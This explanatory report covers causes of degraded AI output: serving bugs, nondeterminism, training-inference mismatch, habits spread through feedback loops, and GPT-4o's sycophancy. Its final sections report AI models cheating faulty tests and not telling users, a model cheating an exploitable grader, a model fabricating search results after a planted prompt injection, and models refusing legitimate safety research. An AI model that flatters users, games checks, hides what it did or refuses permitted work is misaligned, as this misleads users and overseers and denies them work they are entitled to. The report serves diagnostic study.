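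A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a token can vanish this way. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.503. Just above 0.5, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart, so an operation in bfloat16 rounds the highest probability to 0.5039. A second operation, in 32-bit arithmetic, then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5039. The most likely token misses this cutoff by less than 0.001 and every other token misses it by more, so the software discards the token it was supposed to choose.

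In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this disagreement. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second, deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The approximation is meant to cause mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. With certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together) and model configurations, the compiled version instead returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

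Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06, "the" 0.03 and "Lyon" 0.01. If the top-k operation drops "Paris", the software rescales the other three so that they add up to one:

0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30, 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10.

"Lyon" now has a one-in-ten chance of appearing instead of one in a hundred. A user who sees it would reasonably conclude that the model doesn't know the capital of France, even though the network computed the right probabilities.

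The bug was also hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. ByteDance's engineers had a similar problem with defective chips, whose error rates fell under heavy monitoring.

### Why it took weeks

The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's tests showed nothing unusual. The fault may have been too small for a benchmark to detect. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a healthy model answers 80% of them correctly. The standard error of the score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is 1.8 percentage points. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points. Two independent runs would need about 31,000 questions each for a difference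 that small to reach two standard errors. To detect the fault, the test questions would also have to pass through the same routing software as users' requests, and Anthropic wasn't running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems at the time.

Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made the tests even less sensitive. If a test scores only the final answer, a wrong token along the way may not affect the score.

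Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can see them, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The complaints contradicted each other because each fault caused different symptoms and affected different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's, and the other two faults didn't affect those services at all. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

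Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how gradually the company came to understand the faults. On 9 September, the log listed two resolved faults, the misrouting and the compiler error. Engineers had already rolled back the change that corrupted token probabilities, but the log didn't list that fault, and Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, one of the models the fault had affected. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models listed as affected by the compiler error.

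### Reference runs and rollbacks

Specific reports from users helped the engineers separate the faults, and the company developed new evaluations that could better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. The decisive evidence for the compiler error came when the engineers reduced the problem to a short program that ran only the top-k operation. The program gave correct results on CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any computer, and wrong ones on TPUs. It didn't use a language model, so the weights, the prompt and the randomness of sampling couldn't have caused the wrong results.

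A defective TPU could also give different results from a CPU, so the program has to run on several TPUs. Only a compiler error should reappear on all of them.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* collected reactions from other engineers. Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The published program for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to notice that they were wrong. Hearn's criticism is strong, because a check that compared the top-k operation with a plain sort across many batch sizes would have needed neither a benchmark nor a judgement of answer quality. It could still have missed a bug that depended on the surrounding operations. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the benefits of running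 Claude on three kinds of hardware justified the effects on development speed and users' experience.

A rollback is also an experiment, since it reverses one change and shows whether the symptom goes away. The result is harder to interpret when something else changes at about the same time. On 2 September Anthropic rolled back the change that had corrupted the probabilities, and on 4 September it deployed the routing fix. Both faults affected Sonnet 4, so a drop in complaints about that model that week couldn't show how much harm each had done. The engineers never reproduced the compiler error on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there only as a precaution. Reversing one change at a time on separate groups of servers would give a clearer answer, but some users would experience a known fault for longer.

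The December workaround shows that a successful fix doesn't prove the diagnosis. It removed the symptom, and the engineers later found a precision error that explained it, but another bug remained hidden.

### Faults further from the model

Coding assistants add another layer of software around the model, and faults can occur there too. This layer, often called the harness, sends the model its instructions, stores the conversation and carries out the model's commands.

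In October 2025, after complaints about its assistant Codex, OpenAI assigned a small team to propose causes and test them one by one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small problems but no large one. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it. The team also tested each type of hardware, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them.

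One of the smaller problems, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, caused answers to switch language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. Codex uses constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. A bug in this software produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model continued them badly. The symptom closely resembles Claude's Thai greeting, but in that case the serving software corrupted the probabilities, whereas here the network could have computed them correctly from a sequence that the bug had produced.

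The team also compared the raw tokens that reached the model under software versions spanning several months. They found two extra newlines near the list of tools and concluded that these had no effect on performance. Comparing inputs is useful because they should be identical across versions, even when the model's output varies.

A fault can remain even after an investigation finds no large one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes a fault that first shipped in the Codex command-line program on 1 October 2025 and was still there after OpenAI's investigation. He reported its cause and a way to reproduce it in January 2026. By his account, the programs that Codex launched received different environment settings from those in the user's terminal, with no obvious error message. He adds that the fault appeared only in release builds and only on computers with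 certain settings, so a developer testing another build could easily miss it.

Anthropic had a second wave of complaints in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on it on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again gave three causes, all of them in the products around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
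- On 26 March, it introduced a change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. To users it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction four days later.

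The first was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked, and the software worked as intended. The second was a serving fault. It passed code reviews and automated tests partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

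To examine the third change, engineers ran a counterfactual test on the prompt, removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although weeks of testing with a narrower set had found nothing. Because the drop appeared on both models, it is unlikely that a peculiarity of the new one caused it.

Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API, the direct connection that outside developers use, was unaffected. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so they have to trust some of what both post-mortems say. But they can make a similar comparison themselves by sending the same task through the API and the product, with the same effort setting and instructions. If only the product does badly, the problem is probably in the harness.

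Some faults appear only when a system is busy. Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long coding tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, engineers couldn't reproduce the problem locally. They reproduced it only after simulating the production system and increasing the load, and even then three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong.

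The main cause was a conflict over the key-value cache, the memory where a server keeps its calculations about earlier tokens to avoid repeating them. Zhipu used separate machines to read prompts and to write answers. One machine could release part of this memory for a new request while another was still writing an earlier request's data to it. The model then continued from a corrupted record of the conversation. A reference run on a lightly loaded machine would have suggested that the weights were fine, but the engineers still had to recreate the load to find the fault.

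### Why healthy machines disagree

Healthy machines often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, so sending a prompt twice and comparing the answers is an unreliable test for a serving fault. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

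The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so the chance that two randomly chosen runs match is below 8%. An investigator who compared one answer from a suspect server with one from a healthy server would almost always find a difference, even if nothing was wrong.

The differences begin with rounding, because a rounded total depends on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example with 0.003. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this order changes in serving because batch sizes vary, not because processor cores finish in a random order, as many engineers assumed. The operations that a language model needs to generate text normally give identical results if the whole batch is identical. When there are many requests to process, a chip can give each core a complete sum, but when there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and adds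 the numbers in a different order. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which no individual user can see or control.

Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different context, and the answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant versions of the relevant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. A company might not accept that delay for ordinary traffic, but it could keep a deterministic mode for reference runs. Any difference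 between those runs, even in the last bit, would then need an explanation.

Even a deterministic setup may give different results on another GPU or software version, because the numbers may be added in a different order. A comparison between TPUs and Nvidia chips therefore has to allow for small differences, and it works better with probabilities than with finished answers. An investigator can feed the same fixed text to both systems and record the probability each gives to every token. Fixing the text prevents one early difference from changing everything after it, and the probabilities help the investigator tell small rounding differences from the kind of error that makes a Thai word likely in an English sentence.

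### When a serving difference changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, the serving software can change the model itself, because any difference between what the serving engine and the training engine compute becomes part of what the model learns.

Let q again be the serving engine's probability for a token, and p the training engine's probability with the same weights. Because the token came from the serving engine, the update should give it a weight of

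k = p / q.

This correction is called importance sampling. For the anomalous tokens in *LongCat-Next*, q was above 0.4 and p was as low as 0.01. When p is 0.01, the correct weight is at most 0.025, so without the correction the token counts at least 40 times too much. *LongCat-Next* reports that the remedy was strict filtering, which kept the noisy data out of training.

The zero-mismatch engine mentioned earlier provides evidence that such differences can cause a collapse by themselves. In one experiment, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compared it with vLLM, a widely used serving engine, on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. The vLLM run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067.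 The run with the zero-mismatch engine kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a score of 0.534. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment on another model, reward also collapsed without a correction, but training ran smoothly with importance weights or with an exact match between the engines.

Engineers often track KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, but it can miss the early stages of this problem. In many systems, the training engine recomputes the old probabilities before the comparison, so the calculation compares the training engine with itself and leaves out the serving engine. In a smaller Qwen model trained this way, two standard estimates of KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

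Using the serving engine's recorded probabilities in the comparison didn't solve the problem either. In a test covering the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction implied by the rewards, compared with none with the exact engine.

The worst mismatches occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks (experts). A small rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts, which changes the input to every later layer. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the engines in each token's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. The gaps stayed close to zero in an ordinary model, as expected from rounding error. Most were also small in a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were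 very large, and these extremes grew as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

If the gap in log-odds is ε, the correct weight is

k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε.

Suppose the odds differ by a factor of three, so e^ε = 3. The weight is then 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.8 for one with p = 0.1, so the same numerical disagreement has a much larger effect when the prediction is uncertain. Very large weights make the updates erratic, so most methods cap them, which introduces a bias. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as p rises, so that it takes effect at the same size of gap at every level of confidence. It gave the best average results on three mixture-of-experts models, all tested on mathematics.

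Researchers disagree about the root cause. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame bfloat16. FP16 uses more of its 16 bits for precision and fewer for range, so its numbers near 1 are eight times closer together than bfloat16's. Switching both engines to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable across several models and algorithms. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, so it can't be treated as fixed background noise, and reports that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level.

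These findings are compatible if rounding starts the disagreement and large updates make it worse. But the total gap also includes the effect of changing weights, so anyone who measures only the total could mistake ordinary weight changes for growing numerical error.

Importance weights correct the updates, but they leave the model tuned to the training engine. The parameters that work best in that engine aren't necessarily the best ones for the serving engine, which users will rely on. Qi and colleagues call this a deployment gap. A model can therefore do slightly worse in use than its training measurements suggest, even when no chip is defective and neither engine has a bug.

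## How do feedback loops create a habit and spread it?

A reinforcement-learning run trains a model on text it has just written, so a small mismatch between two engines can end up in the weights. Something similar can happen even when the hardware and code work correctly. If a model happens to use an unusual word, and some part of the process favours answers that contain it, those answers become training data and the word becomes more common.

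Outputs can return in three ways:

- Through training data: developers reuse a model's answers to train the same model or its successor.
- Through user ratings: people approve or disapprove of answers, and training rewards whatever they approved of.
- Within one session: the model reads its own earlier text, or the effects of its earlier actions, and continues from there.

Unlike loops that run through reused data and ratings, a loop within a session doesn't change the model's weights. It usually ends with the session, unless the model has saved its mistake somewhere. For example, if a coding assistant wrongly writes in a project file that a server is offline, every later session that opens the file starts with the same error.

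A feedback loop amplifies an odd word that chance, a reward or a serving fault has already produced, so investigators have to find the source as well as the loop.

### Direct and hidden loops

The idea of feedback loops in machine learning is older than chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, describes the long-term problems caused by building machine-learning systems quickly. It observes that live systems which update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes it hard for engineers to predict what a model will do before they release it.

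In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. For example, a news site might use a model to decide which articles go at the top of the page. Readers click on what they see, and the next version of the model learns from the clicks. If the model ranks a good article too low, the article gets few clicks, and the low ranking then looks correct.

Sculley and colleagues say that engineers should, in theory, use bandit algorithms, which sometimes choose an option just to learn more about it. But these algorithms may not scale to the number of options in a real system. It is more practical to make some choices at random or to keep part of the data free of the model's influence.

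In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world, even if they are otherwise unconnected. In one of the paper's examples, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. If the product system improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. In another, two investment companies each run a model that predicts the stock market. A bug in one model changes what its owner buys, which can change how the other company bids. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they work slowly, for instance because engineers seldom update the models.

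Developers create a direct loop when they fine-tune a language model on its own answers. A hidden loop can form when people publish text that a chatbot wrote and another company collects it for pre-training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the words and phrases that chatbots overuse, including an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Later models that train on those abstracts can learn any habits they contain.

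### Tracing the goblins

The best public record of a training-data loop is OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin". In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. These increases could suggest that the new model was responsible, but users' topics also change over time, and OpenAI thinks the habit may have started earlier.

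The word became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is a good argument against a general trend, but the pattern is still a correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and a request for playful language could bring out goblins in a model that had never received a reward for them.

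The researchers next used Codex to compare training rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic, but the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways and earned their scores for that. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical answers and score them again. The link from reward to behaviour needs less proof, because reinforcement learning is designed to make highly rewarded text more probable.

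This explained the goblins in Nerdy but not the ones elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. The rates themselves could still be far apart. For example, if the rate rises from 3% to 9% with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it, both have tripled. The parallel rise suggests that the habit was spreading from Nerdy to the rest of the model, but some other reward could have raised both rates. Training a second copy without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a run.

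The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. From this, OpenAI inferred a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those answers mentioned creatures, creatures became more common in rollouts, and some rollouts became fine-tuning data for the next model. Finding the words in the data establishes that the habit had a route back into training, but not how much of it spread that way.

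Two later events come closer to an experiment. In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This is causal evidence that the setting was producing mentions, but it reveals little about the loop. Total mentions would fall by about 66% with no change in the weights if former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the ordinary rate. The release of GPT-5.5 is more informative. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had encouraged it.

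OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction suppresses the habit only in Codex, because the habit is still in the model's weights.

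### How a habit leaves the setting where it began

The weakest step in this explanation is the spread from Nerdy to everything else. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this spread on two small open models. They generated thousands of answers containing "goblin" and fine-tuned the models on them under various system prompts. One was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and others told the model to be an angel or a merchant. They then counted uses of "goblin" under the training prompt and under different ones.

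In one experiment, some models first learned the habit with no system prompt at all and then trained on it again under a persona prompt. Averaged over three persona prompts, the share of answers that mentioned goblins was:

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

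Persona training on its own barely affected behaviour under other prompts. When it followed training without a system prompt, it raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays without special instructions, which they believe influences its behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training spread widely if it changes this default persona, but tend to stay confined to the training persona if that persona is far from the default. Across 120 fine-tuned models with four habits, behaviour stayed more confined the further the training prompt's internal representation was from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

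If the same holds for large models, the creature words in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data may, besides their direct effect, have made later persona training leak. But the experiment's conditions were quite different. Every example contained a goblin, the models had only four and eight billion weights, and they learned by imitation instead of from rewards. Rewarded behaviour may leak more easily. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under an expert-programmer prompt with a grader it could cheat. The model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and 41.8% with no system prompt.

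The researchers also found a way to reduce a habit's spread to other prompts. When they trained a model to mention goblins under a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, the word appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Adding the original model's ordinary answers, written without a system prompt, to the training data cut this to 4.0% without weakening the habit under the training prompt.

### When a rare habit grows

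A simple model helps to explain why some habits spread and others disappear. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from OpenAI. Let x be the share of a model's answers that contain the habit. Selection, by a reward or a person, multiplies the odds of the habit by k. A share m of the next model's training data consists of the selected answers, and the rest never contains the habit. If the next model copies the frequency in its data, its own share will be

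x(next) = m × kx / (1 − x + kx).

For example, suppose a developer keeps the better-scoring of two answers, and an answer with the word always scores higher than one without it. If the word is rare, it will appear about twice as often in the chosen answers as in all the answers, so k is about 2.

When x is small, the denominator is close to 1 and each generation multiplies the habit by about mk. A rare habit therefore grows only if mk is greater than 1. Growth stops when x(next) equals x, which happens at

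x = (mk − 1) / (k − 1).

With k = 2 and m = 0.6, mk is 1.2 and the habit settles at 20% of answers. With m = 0.4, mk is 0.8 and it dies out. Starting from 1% of answers and keeping k at 2, the model gives these results:

| Generation | m = 0.4 | m = 0.6 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 13% | Over 99.9% |

The last column resembles what can happen inside a single reinforcement-learning run, where the model writes all the training text. In such a run, a habit grows if it has any lasting advantage in reward, unless another part of the training counteracts it. Between generations of models, growth is slower because fresh human text dilutes the habit.

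A loop can also make a habit more common without sustaining its growth. Suppose human text contains the word at a low rate b. If mk is below 1, the habit settles at about

b × (1 − m) / (1 − mk),

which is 3b when k = 2 and m = 0.4. A habit that triples and then stays level could therefore come from a loop that is too weak to run away. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 would be compatible with a weak loop, the start of a strong one or a single change in training with no loop at all.

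The model also suggests why OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data. Without the reward, k falls to 1 and the habit shrinks to m times its previous level in each generation, a drop of only 10% if m is 0.9. Filtering removes the habit directly from the reused answers. Nobody can calculate k from OpenAI's 76.2%, because that figure is the share of datasets in which creature answers had an advantage, not the size of the advantage.

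### When users supply the reward

A year before the goblin report, a different signal changed ChatGPT's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback.

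OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

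Changing the weights of reward signals can make training strengthen a behaviour it used to discourage. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.62. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes when the weight of the main reward falls below 60%.

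OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the results weren't independent evidence of its quality.

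Research reviewed by Wu and colleagues supports the idea that ratings favour flattery. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that validating advice made participants more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, which raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points but did not lower their standard benchmark scores. OpenAI's evaluations may have looked normal because they missed a similar problem.

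OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night to reduce it, and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The rollback confirmed that the update was responsible, but because it reversed every change at once, it couldn't show whether the ratings were the cause. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To identify the cause, its engineers would have had to retrain the combined model several times, leaving out one change each time. Testing each change by itself wouldn't be enough, since the harm may have come from the combination.

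The episode also provides evidence of only one pass through the loop. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, presumably before people's ratings of the flattering answers could shape another model. Later that year, a slower loop formed as users' preferences influenced which model stayed in service, regardless of the reward in training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, recounts how users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users and in October promised a new version with more of the personality they had liked.

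### When a model reads its own mistakes

Each answer in a conversation becomes part of the context for the next, so one mistake can make others more likely. But long tasks often fail even when errors don't affect later steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 69 steps without an error is 0.99^69, or about 50%. To establish that there is a feedback loop, researchers have to show that earlier errors raise the error rate.

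*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a simple addition task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to a set of common words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, because otherwise one mistake would make every later turn look like a failure.

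Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew. Either the length or the earlier mistakes could have been the cause, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a history full of mistakes makes more mistakes likely.

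Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Removing older turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

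The effect depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a counter that a model writes down and reads back at every step. The counter worked where the running total had failed, which the paper attributes to the counter being easier, since it only requires adding one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested proprietary models on spatial puzzles and found that mistakes in the context can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise give confidently. For GPT-4.1, success on a puzzle in a clean context correlated only weakly (0.13) with success after two earlier errors. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations measure whether the same puzzles stayed easy and don't show how much accuracy fell.

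A model can pick up rules from its own text as well as arithmetic errors. In the Keeper dispute, Anthropic suggested that Claude sometimes holds too firmly to rules it has made for itself, which would be a loop of this kind.

### Testing for a loop

**Breaking the feedback loop.** If a behaviour depends on a loop, it should weaken when the outputs are no longer fed back to the model. Within a session, an investigator can easily test this by correcting or deleting the earlier answers and running the same turn again. For a training-data loop, developers can train two copies from the same checkpoint, removing the model's own examples of the habit from one copy's data while keeping the rest of the data and the reward the same. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, which made sense as a repair but made it impossible to tell which change mattered more. Tracing the habit to single training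 examples is a finer version of this test.

Suppressing the output in one product doesn't stop the feedback loop if the model still produces it elsewhere. The Codex instruction could also have hidden the habit from anyone tracking word counts in that product. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can compare its behaviour with and without it.

If a feedback loop between models is spreading a habit, the habit should become gradually more common with each generation. In the simple model above, a rare habit grows by about the same factor each time. A single jump followed by a level rate suggests a one-off change or a weak loop. Investigators should give every model the same prompts, because in live traffic a change in the rate may come from what people ask rather than from the model. They also need to know which version they are testing, because a comparison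 by name can miss a change. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version that repeated itself less and kept the same name.

If a feedback loop is causing a habit, the habit should be stronger where the loop operates than where it doesn't. Nerdy can be compared with the other personalities in this way, but users chose their own personality, so the difference could partly reflect the people who chose each one. Giving both settings identical prompts removes that problem. To test the effect of ratings, a company could randomly select some users, exclude their feedback from training and train a second model without the rating signal. It would then need to judge both models by something other than approval, such as whether they correct a user's factual mistake.

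Hidden loops make it difficult to find a comparison group that they haven't affected. A rival company's model may be a poor comparison for ChatGPT's goblins, because the web has contained many articles and jokes about them since April 2026, and any company may have collected these for pre-training. An older model with fixed weights is a safer comparison, because nothing written since can have changed it.

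## Did the model make a mistake or follow a learned strategy?

OpenAI could explain a model's overuse of the word "goblin" by finding the reward and the data behind it, because the habit achieved nothing for the model. Other unwanted actions help a model finish its task, as when a coding assistant disables a check that is blocking its work. The assistant may have misread its instructions, or it may have learned to get around obstacles, and each problem needs a different fix.

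### One action, several motives

A harmful action counts as misalignment, not a mistake, only if the model knew that its user didn't want it. Whether the action was strategic is a separate question. Suppose a model fails a test on purpose because it has misread a document as a request to fail. The model is acting strategically, since it chooses wrong answers in order to fail, but it is mistaken about what people want.

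A model's action alone rarely shows whether it made a mistake or followed a learned strategy. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model made up search results after testers had planted false, defamatory material about the company. The model had treated the planted text as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. It had been trained to ignore such attacks, but here doing so looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf. Claude models have also refused to help with certain safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. When Anthropic looked into similar refusals by Opus 4.6, it found that the model may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found another explanation for bad behaviour by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model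 often treats a test environment as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences.

Two models can also break the same rule but differ in what they tell the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks that included a test contradicting the rest of the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts and Kimi K3 in 83 of 120, both by rewriting the solution so that the faulty test passed. In a binary search task, for example, Gemini's program returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test and used a correct method for every other input. Kimi explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cases and asked the team to correct the test, while Gemini never mentioned it. Kimi's explanations show that it had recognised the problem. Gemini's silence is harder to interpret, although code that singles out one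 input suggests that it had located the conflict too.

Asking the models beforehand wouldn't have helped. When asked what they would do in 200 dilemmas, Kimi never chose a shortcut and Gemini chose one only twice.

### From reading to testing

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model acted as it did. *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step procedure and applies it in six environments where models did something worrying. Investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test these by changing the environment, and they add other methods where useful. They can't check their conclusions about a model's motives against a known answer, so the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. Agreement counts for less if the experiments could fail for the same reason.

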